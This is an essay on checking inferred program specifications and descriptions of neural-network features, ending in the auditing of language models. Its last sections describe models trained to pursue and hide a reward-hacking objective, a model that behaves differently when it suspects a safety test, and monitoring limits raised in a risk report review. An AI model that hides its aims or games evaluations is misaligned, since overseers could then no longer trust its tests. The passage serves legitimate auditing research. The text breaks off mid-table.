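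Older software can also supply the standard. In *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied networks that choose the quality of streamed video or the rate at which a computer sends data. Engineers had long used and trusted hand-written algorithms for both tasks. The tool SpecTRA collects records of how several of these algorithms behaved and finds conditions in which all of them avoided certain choices. For example, if there are six video qualities and every older algorithm picks one of the lowest two when the player has almost run out of stored video, the specification forbids the other four in those conditions.

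Using several algorithms makes it less likely that a quirk of one becomes a rule. Chaudhary and colleagues report that their specifications exposed previously unknown weaknesses in leading networks for both tasks. But they offer the specifications as guidance rather than strict requirements, because engineers adopt a network to improve on the older algorithms, which may require departing from them. No comparable set of trusted algorithms exists for most of what a language model does.

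### Proofs that use an account of how a network works

AutoSpec and SpecTRA specify only a network's inputs and outputs. Interpretability researchers also try to recover the algorithm inside. Michaud and colleagues' MIPS turns small networks into Python code, which people can read and analyse. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) note in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* that the networks MIPS studies are two-dimensional recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. A proof about the Python code applies to the network only if somebody also proves that the two agree on every relevant input.

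Gross and colleagues work on the network itself. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and about 8,000 parameters, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%. There are only 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so one can prove a model's accuracy by running it on all of them. That would be impossible for a language model, and the researchers wanted to know whether understanding a model could shorten the proof.

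The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, while the order of the numbers has little effect. For the input 12, 11, 11, 11, the head gives about 53% of its attention to the 12 and 47% to the three 11s together.

The first shortcut is to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. If the model is right on a certain set of these inputs, it must also be right on the original input. For the input 5, 9, 40, 12, the set includes 5, 5, 40, 12 and 9, 9, 40, 12. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. For instance, some treat all numbers well below the maximum alike, because the head gives them little attention. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof assumes the value that would reduce the model's accuracy most.

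| Method | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without one algebraic refinement | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The calculation gives a valid lower bound on accuracy for any network of the same design, even if the explanation is wrong for that network. A wrong explanation can make the bound too low but never too high. This differs from a detection score, which a false description can raise. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents such proofs as a general method for grading explanations on both accuracy and simplicity, and cites later work from 2024 and 2025 that uses the method.

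Gross and colleagues found some support for this use. Several of their proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. The more closely a model fit this assumption, the higher the accuracy the proof could guarantee, even among proofs of the same length. In the clearest case, closeness of fit accounted for 41% of the variation in guaranteed accuracy between models.

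The main obstacle is small errors without a known pattern. A proof that approximates several parts of a model separately must allow for all the errors adding up in the same harmful direction, although in the actual model they may largely cancel. When Gross and colleagues approximated three of the head's matrices separately, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They expect the same difficulty in networks with many layers, and suggest arguments about typical errors instead of the worst case, though these would give up the certainty of a proof.

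### Circuits with guarantees

A proof can also concern a circuit's agreement with the full network. Researchers usually test this agreement on sampled inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead require that the circuit's output f_C and the network's output f_G satisfy

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ

for every input z in the neighbourhood of the chosen images. A verifier normally examines one network, so they join a copy of the circuit to the full network, give both the same input, and ask whether the outputs can ever differ by more than δ.

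Their search starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove the inequality. They compared this with the same search using sampled inputs, on small image classifiers of the kind used in verification competitions. The components were neurons for MNIST and filters for the other three datasets. A filter is a group of neurons that detects a local pattern.

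| Images | Sampled search: circuits that stay within δ | Sampled search: size and time | Search with proofs: size and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 components, 0.2 s | 19.2 components, 2,971 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 components, 0.3 s | 15.8 components, 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 components, 0.1 s | 29.6 components, 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 components, under 0.1 s | 6.8 components, 180 s |

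All the circuits from the search with proofs stay within δ because the search accepts no others. The more informative result is that the sampled circuits often failed close to the images used to find them, even though the proved circuits needed only a few more components.

In these experiments, the researchers set the removed components to zero. A circuit might depend on that choice, so they also looked for circuits that work with any values the removed components could take on inputs in the region. The verifier can also prove that a circuit has this property. Of the circuits found in the usual way, with the removed components fixed at zero or at their average, only 33% to 63% passed this check, depending on the images.

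Hadad and colleagues also examine what it means for a circuit to be as small as possible. Suppose a network has inputs x₁ and x₂, one component that copies x₂, and two that copy x₁. The output is 1 if an odd number of the three components are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output always equals x₂. Removing only one copy of x₁ makes the output wrong whenever x₁ is 1, but removing both leaves it correct. A search that removes one component at a time may therefore keep all three when one is enough.

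They prove that this cannot happen if adding components to an acceptable circuit always leaves it acceptable. They also give conditions under which this holds for the two guarantees together. Even then, the search may miss the smallest circuit overall, because a completely different set of components may be smaller.

The guarantees hold only near the chosen images, and they do not show what the circuit computes. An auditor could prove that 19 filters reproduce a network's behaviour near a picture of a dog and still not know what any of the filters detects. Hadad and colleagues also acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle the most advanced models.

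### Properties that nobody has defined

In all of these cases, the researchers could write the property as a formula. "The largest of four numbers" needs only one line. Gross and colleagues note that their method can cover any aspect of performance "for which we have a formal specification", but a description such as "detects deception" has no formal specification. Before anyone can verify it, somebody has to define which texts are deceptive and how active the feature must be to count as detecting them.

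Engineers train networks for tasks they cannot define precisely, but a verifier needs a precise definition. Geng and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem. Checking the feature on a list of texts that people have labelled as deceptive establishes nothing about other texts. A second network trained on those labels could classify any text, but a proof would then show only that the feature agrees with the second network, including its mistakes.

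An auditor could instead choose a narrow definition, such as counting a reply as deceptive only if it contradicts a record that the model has just read. Suppose the record says that a car maker recalled a model last year, and a customer asks whether the car is safe. The reply "there have been no recalls this year" is true and consistent with the record, so it is not deceptive by this definition, although it may well mislead the customer. A verifier might correctly prove that a feature is active on every reply that meets the definition and on no others, but the feature would be inactive on this reply.

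A definition of deception can also be so narrow that no reply meets it, which makes "the model never deceives" trivially true of every model. Jin and colleagues guard against a similar problem by discarding any rule whose output range is so wide that almost any network would satisfy it. To check a definition of deception, an auditor would need examples that it must include and others that it must exclude, and people would have to judge those examples without relying on the definition.

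## Studies of people judging inferred statements

When tests and proofs don't settle whether a statement is true, somebody usually has to read it and decide whether to keep it. Engineers do this when they turn Daikon's output into regression tests, and auditors do it when they accept or reject a feature's description. This review removes false statements only if the reviewers can recognise them.

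### Thirty students and Daikon's invariants

*Understanding User Understanding* (Staats, Hong and colleagues, 2012) tested how well students at two South Korean universities could judge inferred invariants. Eleven graduate students at KAIST and 19 undergraduates at Kyungpook National University each received one of three Java classes: an array-based stack, a matrix class or a polynomial class. The researchers ran Daikon on each class with 1,000 randomly generated tests and obtained 84 to 127 invariants per class, of which 65% to 83% were correct.

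The researchers had hoped to verify the invariants with a static checker, but none of the roughly ten they tried was usable. So they tried to refute each invariant with 100,000 random tests, and then with 24 hours of tests from a generator written for that class. Three of the researchers examined the remaining invariants by hand and accepted any they could not refute. Every invariant they counted as false is therefore certainly false, but a few they counted as correct may also be false.

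The students first spent 20 to 25 minutes writing their own invariants to learn the code. They then had 35 minutes (Kyungpook) or an hour (KAIST) to mark Daikon's invariants as correct or incorrect, and could leave some blank. They worked from printouts and could not run anything. The researchers told them to assume the program was correct, so they only had to judge whether each invariant matched the code.

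| Students and class | Correct invariants misjudged | False invariants misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| KAIST, stack | 9.1% | 44.5% |
| KAIST, matrix | 24.1% | 26.1% |
| KAIST, polynomials | 28.6% | 53.9% |
| Kyungpook, stack | 25.5% | 58.6% |
| Kyungpook, matrix | 31.0% | 39.9% |
| Kyungpook, polynomials | 31.7% | 45.3% |

The paper's introduction gives 39.8% as the highest error rate for correct invariants, but its results support 31.7%. The percentages also appear to count blank answers as errors, so people probably made outright mistakes somewhat less often.

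Review at this level improves a list of invariants only slightly. The stack had 55 correct invariants and 30 false ones, a precision of 65%. Suppose the average undergraduate kept every false invariant they failed to mark as false and dropped every correct one they failed to mark as correct. The list would then have 41 correct invariants and about 18 false ones. Precision would rise to 70%, but 14 correct invariants would be lost. Under the same assumptions, the average graduate student would raise precision for the matrix class from 82% to 93% but lose 25 correct invariants.

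Individuals differed widely. The three graduate students who had the stack recognised 9, 12 and 29 of its 30 false invariants.

### The search for an explanation

Staats and colleagues could not explain why some students did better or why some invariants were harder. They compared the results with the students' grades, programming experience and confidence, and with each invariant's length, operators and number of variables. No correlation exceeded 0.3, and none was consistent across classes and universities. Combining the factors did not explain the differences either. They also found no evidence that students did worse on the larger classes, although with about six undergraduates per class, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

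The researchers found that the students who correctly judged the hardest invariants tended to be the best students overall, and took this as evidence that some hidden property makes certain invariants difficult. But the same pattern would appear if all invariants were equally hard and only chance made some look harder. Suppose one student is right 90% of the time and two others 50%. When only one of the three judges an invariant correctly, that person is the best student in 82% of cases, so the average overall accuracy of those who were right is about 83%. When all three are right, the average is 63%.

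Staats and colleagues examined false invariants that more than 80% of students had misjudged, and found that most involved unusual cases. For example, the stack's `top` procedure returns null when the stack is empty, and Daikon reported that it returns null only then. This is false, because a program can push a null onto the stack and read it back. In the matrix class, some procedures let a caller change the stored dimensions without changing the array, which breaks invariants that relate the two. Other invariants used one of Daikon's own comparison functions, which treats two nulls as unequal. The tests did not cover these unusual cases and the students did not think of them, so the students accepted the false invariants that Daikon had inferred.

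*Case Studies and Tools for Contract Specifications* (2014), by Schiller, Donohue and colleagues, criticises the study for hiding Daikon's preconditions from the students. Staats and colleagues had removed them because a precondition depends on what the programmer intended, and because some were plainly false and confused people in trial runs. But without preconditions, a student has to guess which values a procedure may receive. The invariant about `top`, for example, is false if callers may add nulls and true otherwise. Some of the recorded errors may therefore have been reasonable guesses about preconditions the students never saw.

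An earlier experiment by Nimmer and Ernst had more encouraging results. As Staats and colleagues summarise it, 33 people, mostly graduate students, used Daikon's output and the static checker ESC/Java to verify small programs. Daikon's output made success more likely on two of the three programs, and participants usually found it easy to remove false invariants, except those that ESC/Java handled poorly.

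The two results are compatible because the participants had different tasks. A person using ESC/Java can delete an invariant that the checker fails to prove and run the checker again, while a person without ESC/Java has to think of the counterexample. The earlier study supports human review when a checker does most of the filtering, which is rarely the case for descriptions of neural networks.

### Two developers and their own programs

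Students reading unfamiliar code may do worse than programmers who know the program. Schiller and colleagues gave two developers of open-source C# programs a tool that displayed Daikon's invariants beside their code. With one click, a developer could insert an invariant as a run-time check, or dismiss it as false or as an implementation detail. Each developer worked for about an hour and then gave an interview.

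The first participant, who worked on a news reader, inserted 13 invariants and marked 28 as false. Eight of the 28 were claims that some value never changes. The researchers had collected the trace by using the program normally with a single username and password, which is enough to make Daikon report such constants.

The second developer, who worked on a code search engine, inserted 35 invariants and marked none as false. One inserted invariant was wrong because it required a piece of text always to have the same value. This developer chose invariants by asking how other people might misuse a procedure and how future versions of the code might fail. An invariant that the developer neither inserted nor marked as false could therefore have been false, or true but uninteresting.

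The first developer also declined many true invariants, saying that checks belong only on procedures that other modules can call, slow the program down, and clutter the code. When the interviewer pointed out that the checks could be switched off, the developer still did not want them. Schiller and colleagues note that this conflicts with the developer's stated aim of finding bugs caused by threads (parts of a program that run at the same time), since checks on internal procedures would help locate those bugs.

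Two developers are too few to estimate an error rate, but their choices show why any review is hard to interpret. A reviewer may accept a statement because it is true, useful or merely harmless, and may reject one because it is false or unwanted. An auditor can count accepted descriptions as correct only if reviewers were asked to judge correctness alone.

### Paid raters and descriptions of neurons

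Researchers who ask people to rate neuron descriptions have usually shown them the inputs that activate the neuron most and asked how well the description fits. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that this method measures only recall, so it favours descriptions that are too broad. The method also ignores inputs that activate the neuron only weakly.

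The final version of that study, *Beyond Top Activations*, asks raters a different question. They see a description and 15 images, and select the images in which the concept is present. They do not see the neuron's activations or judge whether the description seems plausible. The researchers then calculate the correlation between the raters' answers and the activations,

ρ = average over images of (a × c)

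where a is the neuron's activation on an image and c is the concept's presence, both measured in standard deviations from their means.

Labelling all 50,000 images in the collection for a single description would cost about $600. A small random sample is cheaper but often useless. If 50 of the images show a lizard, a random sample of 180 has an 84% chance of containing none of them, in which case it can't be used to test the description "lizard".

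The researchers therefore sample the most informative images more often. SigLIP, a model that takes little compute to run, estimates how likely each image is to show the concept. They draw a fifth of the sample uniformly and the rest with probability proportional to the size of a × c, using SigLIP's estimate for the unknown c. To avoid biasing the result, they multiply each selected image's contribution by its chance of selection under uniform sampling divided by its actual chance. This sampling method reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

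The raters, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, were wrong about 23% of the time. Such errors matter most for rare concepts. If 10 of 1,000 images show a lizard, a single rater with that error rate would correctly select about 8 and wrongly select about 228. The researchers collected three ratings for each image and combined them with Bayes' rule, which also takes into account how common the concept is. With a starting probability of 5%:

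| Raters who say the concept is present | Majority vote | Probability by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | Present | 66% |
| 2 of 3 | Present | 15% |
| 1 of 3 | Absent | 2% |

The starting probability can also come from SigLIP. If it is 60%, two votes out of three raise it to 83%. Combining ratings this way reduced the number needed by a factor of about three. Together, the two methods cut the cost of the study, which covered 1,000 descriptions with 180 images each, from around $90,000 to $2,160.

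The study compared five description methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* came first, even when limited to one concept per neuron, probably because it was the only method designed to fit the whole range of activations. The agent MAIA, which designs its own experiments, and another method based on language models did no better than simpler methods. Their descriptions were sometimes very accurate, but they varied more in quality and often fitted only the highest activations.

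Even the best method averaged a correlation of only about 0.2. At that level, the presence of the described concept accounts for about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activity. Many of these neurons may have no short description, which could partly explain the low correlation.

### Using a description to predict or audit

A description that correlates weakly with activity could still help someone make a decision. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this for a simple prediction. Three people read descriptions of autoencoder features and, for 50 features each, chose which of two similar texts activated the feature. They averaged 43.7 correct answers out of 50 with descriptions from the best method and 31.7 with descriptions from Activation Oracles, a model trained to answer questions about activations. Guessing would give 25.

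One feature in the study responds to the programming language Dart. Its standard description on Neuronpedia, a public collection, was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A reviewer who saw only snippets of Dart would have little reason to reject that description. But when a language model used it to write a text about web development, the feature's activation was zero. With a description that named Dart and one of its libraries, the feature's activation on the resulting text was 135.5.

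He and colleagues use this kind of failure to train their own description-writing model. The model proposes several descriptions of a feature, and another model writes texts from each one. Each description's score is the feature's highest activation on its texts. Training favours the highest-scoring description over plausible ones that scored lower. Because one strongly activating text is enough for a high score, the score does not directly penalise a description that is too broad.

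*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes valuing an explanation by the decisions it improves. It includes a task close to an audit, which requires more than choosing between two texts. The judge reads a prompt and a model's reply, with or without descriptions of the most important features, and decides whether somebody trained the model to be toxic. The judge is the language model Qwen3-14B, standing in for a person. The comparison can show that descriptions help Qwen3-14B, but finding out whether they help a human auditor requires the same experiment with people.

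Descriptions can also mislead an auditor who uses them to choose which features to examine. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) selected features whose activity tracked the quality of summaries that a language model was grading. Few of the features' Neuronpedia descriptions mentioned anything like writing style or errors. Many were about numbers, and 36% of the described features concerned topics with no evident relation to evaluating text. A small language model had written all of these descriptions from the features' top activations. An auditor who searched the descriptions for "quality" would have missed most of these features.

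### People and models as judges

Language models already do most of the judging, including for detection scores. This seems reasonable when the goal is to rank methods, because Oikarinen and colleagues found that the methods that scored well with SigLIP also scored well with people. In the final study, SigLIP alone estimated the correlations with only about 15% more error than the human study (for example, 23% instead of 20%).

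This agreement is not fully independent, because the researchers used SigLIP to choose the five methods that people evaluated, to help select the images, and to set starting probabilities for combining the ratings. The winning method also used SigLIP to produce its descriptions. In the 2025 version, the same method still came first when the researchers combined the ratings without SigLIP's probabilities, which is somewhat reassuring. But a method that SigLIP scored too low at the first stage would not have reached the human raters.

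People and models with similar average accuracy may still make different mistakes, in which case one could correct the other. If raters err independently 23% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 13% of the time and a majority of nine only 3.5%. Asking the same language model repeatedly may help much less, because it is likely to misread the text in the same way each time. Human errors are not always independent either. More than 80% of students misjudged some of the false invariants, and for those a larger panel would have been more likely to choose the wrong answer.

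A low score from a language-model judge is also ambiguous. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that it is hard to tell how much such a judge's score reflects the quality of the description, the quality of the judging, or the interpretability of the feature itself. Giving people the same description and texts can help identify a weak judge. If people predict the activations well and the model does not, the description contains enough information and the model failed to use it.

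### What a reviewer should see

A single run in which a program adds a null would have corrected the students who misjudged the invariant about `top`. If a tool can find such a counterexample, it should discard or correct the statement before anyone reads it. For the statements that remain, the reviewer needs to know what the tests covered. For example, "all 40 calls used the same username" is a better warning than the statement that the username is constant, and "no test added a null" identifies the missing case. Staats and colleagues recommend that tools explain why they produced each invariant and point out gaps in the traces. A developer in Schiller and colleagues' study independently asked to see example values.

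For a feature, the equivalent evidence includes near misses and texts that activate it only weakly. It should also include failed checks, such as the text about web development that did not activate the feature. Showing reviewers only strong examples encourages them to agree with the proposed description.

The wording of the question also matters. "Does this image show a lizard?" is easier for a rater to answer than "Is this a good description of the neuron?", and a computer can then compare the answers with the neuron's activations. An engineer can split a question about an invariant in the same way, by asking whether callers may add nulls and having a tool work out the consequences.

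Reviewers will still make errors, but an auditor can measure them by mixing in statements already known to be true or false. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the planted false descriptions and wrongly reject 10% of the planted correct ones. If they reject 26 of 100 real descriptions, the number of false ones, f, satisfies

0.6f + 0.1(100 − f) = 26

so f is 32. The reviewers have caught about 19 of these, and about 13 remain among the 74 descriptions they accepted. The estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to notice as the real ones, so "activates on bananas" would be a poor substitute for a description that says "dates" when the feature responds only to dates of birth.

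## Use in practice, from running software to audits of AI models

The harm from false statements that survive a review depends on how people use them. An engineer who reads a false invariant may lose a few minutes, but a program that acts on it automatically could delete files or crash a web browser. Tools that use inferred specifications outside the laboratory therefore need some protection against errors in them.

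### Specifications for shell commands

A shell script runs a series of commands, such as `cp`, which copies files, and `rm`, which deletes them. To find dangerous deletions in a script, a static checker needs a specification of what each command does to files. Commands are written in many programming languages, and their source code is often unavailable, so developers of these checkers have written the specifications by hand. *Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that infers them.

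Caruca uses a language model only in the first step, to read the command's manual and list its options and the type of value each one takes. Caruca then runs the command with many combinations of up to four options, and varies the files so that a path may lead to a file, an empty directory, a non-empty directory, or nothing. For `rm`, this gives about 8.7 million combinations. Caruca does each run in a sandbox to protect the rest of the computer, and records what the command reads and which files change. It turns these records into preconditions and postconditions. For example, `rm` deletes a file, but it fails on a directory unless the user adds the option `-r`.

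Caruca infers some properties by comparing runs. For example, tools that speed up scripts can split a command's input and process the parts separately only if this doesn't change the result. Caruca tests this by splitting the input and checking whether the joined outputs match the output for the whole input. The command `grep`, which prints the lines containing a given pattern, passes. With the option `-c`, it prints only the number of matching lines. If two halves of a file contain three and four matching lines, the separate outputs are "3" and "4" but the correct output is "7", so `grep -c` fails. A hand-written specification for PaSh, one of these tools, had listed `grep` as safe to split in all cases.

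Four tools had hand-written specifications for 60 commands that Caruca could run, and Caruca's specifications were correct for 59 of them. The exception was `git`, which needs a directory with particular contents that Caruca does not create. Shseer, a static checker for scripts that damage files, found the bug in each of its 12 test scripts when it used Caruca's specifications. Shseer now takes all its specifications from Caruca.

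The figure of 59 out of 60 comes from a comparison with PaSh's specifications, which were wrong for some options. Lamprou and colleagues therefore compared only the uses that appear in PaSh's own benchmark. They also excluded shell built-ins and undocumented commands. The result shows that Caruca can replace the manual work for these tools, but it is weaker evidence about uses that no person had specified.

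To find out how many real uses Caruca had tested, the researchers collected 666,468 commands from scripts on GitHub. The coverage depends on which commands count as equivalent:

| What counts as a match | Share of commands covered |
|---|---|
| Exactly the same command | 10% |
| Also: different paths of the same type, different whole numbers | 18% |
| Also: different text | 94% |
| Also: a different number of arguments | 98% |

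The large increase in the third row assumes that a command behaves the same way whatever text it receives. This is reasonable for a command that prints text but not for `xargs`, which runs whatever command its text names. When the researchers allowed different text only for commands that print or filter it, Caruca covered 35%. Anyone who tests a language model makes a similar assumption when they treat a few hundred prompts as representative of millions. This assumption can affect the coverage figure more than the number of tests does.

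### Repairing a browser under attack

*Automatically patching errors in deployed software* (Perkins, Kim and colleagues, 2009) presents ClearView, which uses inferred invariants at run time to keep programs working during attacks. ClearView uses a version of Daikon that analyzes compiled programs, so its invariants concern values in the processor and memory instead of named variables.

ClearView first records normal runs and infers invariants that held in all of them. Separate monitors stop the program if it writes outside an allotted area of memory or jumps to code it should not run. After such a failure, ClearView adds checks for the invariants near the point of failure and waits for the attack to recur. If some invariants fail during the attack, it generates patches that force them to hold. It then tries the patches one at a time and discards any that fail to stop the attack or that crash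 the program.

For example, one attack made the Firefox browser calculate a negative length for a piece of text. The copying procedure treated this as a huge positive number and overwrote other parts of memory. ClearView had inferred that the length is always at least 1, so its patch set the length to 1 whenever it was lower, and Firefox survived the attack.

The US defence research agency DARPA hired a security company to test ClearView in 2008. The company's eleven engineers had ClearView's source code, documentation and list of known weaknesses. They attacked Firefox through ten flaws. The monitors blocked all ten attacks, and ClearView produced working patches for seven, taking an average of 4.9 minutes. The other three had different causes:

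| Flaw | Why ClearView produced no patch | Result after the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked number in an image file | The relevant invariant was in a procedure that ClearView was not set to search | A wider search produced a patch |
| Miscalculated size of a memory area | The normal runs did not exercise the code enough to reveal the invariant | More runs would have produced a patch |
| Area too small for a website's name | Daikon had no template comparing a sum of lengths with another length | Still no patch |

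The monitors would have stopped the attacks without the invariants, but the invariants allowed Firefox to continue running. Relying on monitors to detect attacks also limits the harm from false invariants. ClearView enforces an invariant only after a monitor has detected a failure, and only if the invariant fails during the attack. For example, the invariant that a text's length is at least 1 may be false, since text can be empty, but ClearView does not enforce it until somebody attacks that part of the program.

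The attackers also tried to make ClearView damage Firefox. They chose 57 legitimate web pages that Perkins and colleagues had not seen. They found no difference between the patched and original browsers on these pages, and none of the pages triggered an unnecessary patch. However, ClearView had learned invariants only for selected parts of Firefox, and from only twelve pages, which Perkins and colleagues had chosen to exercise functions related to known flaws. Recording a run made Firefox about 300 times slower, so learning from the whole browser would have taken far more computation. The exercise therefore tested the repair method more thoroughly than it tested whether ClearView could learn the right invariants without advance information about where the flaws were.

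A patch that stops an attack can still give the wrong result. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) judged at least four of the nine patches that ClearView eventually produced to be correct. One of these researchers had also worked on ClearView. ClearView was not designed to produce correct output, since the correct response to an attack is sometimes unclear, but a user who needs the right result should not assume that all nine patches give it.

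Other repair tools did much worse on re-examination. GenProg's developers had reported that it fixed 55 of 105 faults. Qi and colleagues found that for 37 of those 55, no patch gave correct outputs even on the tests used to accept it. The patches had passed because some tests checked only that the program finished without reporting an error. GenProg had correctly repaired only two of the 105 faults. The researchers then built Kali, which can only remove code or make it unreachable, and it correctly repaired three. The original success rate could not have shown that GenProg's more elaborate search did no better than deleting code.

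### Comparing versions before an upgrade

Software teams also use inferred specifications to decide whether a new version of a component is safe for a particular program. McCamant and Ernst (2004), in *Early Identification of Incompatibilities in Multi-component Upgrades*, infer one specification from the program's use of the old version and another from runs of the new version. A theorem prover then compares them. In the simplest case, with "old" for the conditions seen in the program's use of the old version and "new" for those of the new version, the upgrade passes if

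old precondition ⇒ new precondition

and

old precondition ∧ new postcondition ⇒ old postcondition

The first line means that the program never gives the new version an input outside the range for which there is evidence. The second means that, on the program's inputs, the new version's results keep every property the old results had. Suppose a program calls a procedure with numbers from 1 to 100 and has always received a positive result. If the new version accepts any positive number and always returns a positive result, the tool approves the upgrade. If the new version can return -1, the tool gives a warning for a person to investigate. A program that ignores the result could still upgrade safely, so the answer depends on which program uses the component.

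McCamant and Ernst used 48 programs to test the method on an upgrade of the Linux C library, which most Linux programs use. Of 76 library procedures, the tool approved 57, correctly warned of differences in 10 and gave false warnings for 9. The genuine differences included changes to `mktime`, which converts a date into a number of seconds, and `utimes`, which sets the times recorded for a file.

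Some warnings arise because the tests are incomplete, not because the component has changed. To identify these, McCamant and Ernst also had the tool compare a version with itself. Any warning from this control must come from the tests or the method, and the control takes little extra work because it uses the same tool and programs. The comparison also tolerates some overfitting, since a false invariant supported by both sets of runs causes no warning. However, such an invariant may hide a difference that more varied runs would reveal.

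### Auditing games

For language models, the closest equivalent of the Firefox exercise is an auditing game, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and others try to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that grade a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on documents about such errors, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. The model also exploited errors it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which supports the claim that it had acquired a general aim and not just a list of habits.

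Four teams investigated the model without knowing about the aim. Three found it by combining sparse autoencoder features, attempts to make the model reveal the aim, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send prompts to the model and read its replies, did not find it.

Investigators in this game used feature descriptions as leads. For example, a feature associated with reward models was active while the model wrote a recipe, which gave them a reason to look for documents about reward models. They could check the lead by reading those documents and testing the model's behaviour, so a wrong description would have wasted their time but not led them to a false conclusion. But the game does not show that the features were necessary, because the successful teams had both the model's internals and its training data, while the unsuccessful team had neither. Anyone who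 thought to search the training data for "reward model" could have found the documents directly. An auditor from outside the company will often lack the training data, and a real model's aim may not come from documents that state it so plainly.

*AuditBench*, a later benchmark by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), compared the methods more directly. It used 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to disclose it, and gave an auditing agent different sets of tools. Tools that look inside the model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent prompts and read replies, especially those in which another language model wrote varied prompts. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the agent. As with Kali, the simpler method did at least as well. However, the hidden behaviours all appeared in the models' replies, which favours methods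 that read replies. A model that behaved well whenever it detected a test would be harder to audit this way.

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, addressed that case. The model had often said during safety tests that it thought it was being tested, so its good behaviour might not have reflected how it would act elsewhere. Researchers found internal directions and features associated with this suspicion, suppressed them, and ran tests again. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often. The suspicion was already visible in the model's replies, and the descriptions of the directions and features supported the claim that it had improved the results, but only the intervention tested whether it affected behaviour.

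### A company's risk report and an outside review

Decisions about a model rely on such results and many other kinds of evidence. According to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers three kinds of catastrophic risk: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic makes eight main claims about the risk from misaligned models. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and present across most situations. Anthropic supports this claim with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the training that these particular models received, and an assessment of the models themselves.

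Descriptions of components could contribute to the last of these arguments. But Anthropic also lists as a limitation that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes, which could weaken more than one argument at once. Suppose a test of an earlier model and a test of the current model would each miss serious misalignment 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, both tests miss it only 4% of the time. But if they always fail together because the models recognise the tests, the second test adds nothing and the misalignment is still missed 20% of the time.

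METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Based partly on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

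Jurkovic and colleagues checked the report's argument but did not examine the model. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's review. The arrangement differed greatly from the Firefox exercise, where outsiders received the code months in advance and tried to break the system. Someone who only reads a report can find a gap in its reasoning, but needs access to a feature to discover that its description is wrong.

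### One audit claim from start to finish

Suppose an auditor has access, and a developer says that an autoencoder feature "is active when the model suspects a test". If this were true, the auditor could use the feature to estimate how often suspicion affects safety tests. The numbers in this example are invented.

The auditor counts the feature as active if its activation exceeds a fixed threshold on any token the model writes. Nobody can observe directly whether the model suspects a test. Whether it is actually in one is a poor substitute, since a model may not recognise a test and may suspect one when it is talking to a real user. The auditor therefore starts with a narrower condition, that the model writes that it may be in a test. The claim becomes that, on English coding tasks, the feature is active in at least 80% of transcripts in which the model writes this, and in at most 2% of transcripts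 from ordinary use.

**Input sources.** The auditor collects 200 test transcripts in which the model's output expresses suspicion, and 3,000 transcripts from ordinary use. Both sets exclude the texts the developer used to find the feature and the texts the auditor used to set the threshold. With 65,000 features to search, the developer could have found one that fits the texts it searched with by chance.

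**Counterexample search.** Ordinary transcripts rarely resemble tests, so the auditor adds three sets of near misses. The results are as follows:

| Texts | Number | Feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in which the model voices suspicion | 200 | 170 (85%) |
| Ordinary use | 3,000 | 30 (1%) |
| Users asking for help with designing an evaluation | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Stories in which a character suspects a trap | 100 | 5 (5%) |
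| Real requests with placeholder names and round numbers | 100 | 90 (90%) |

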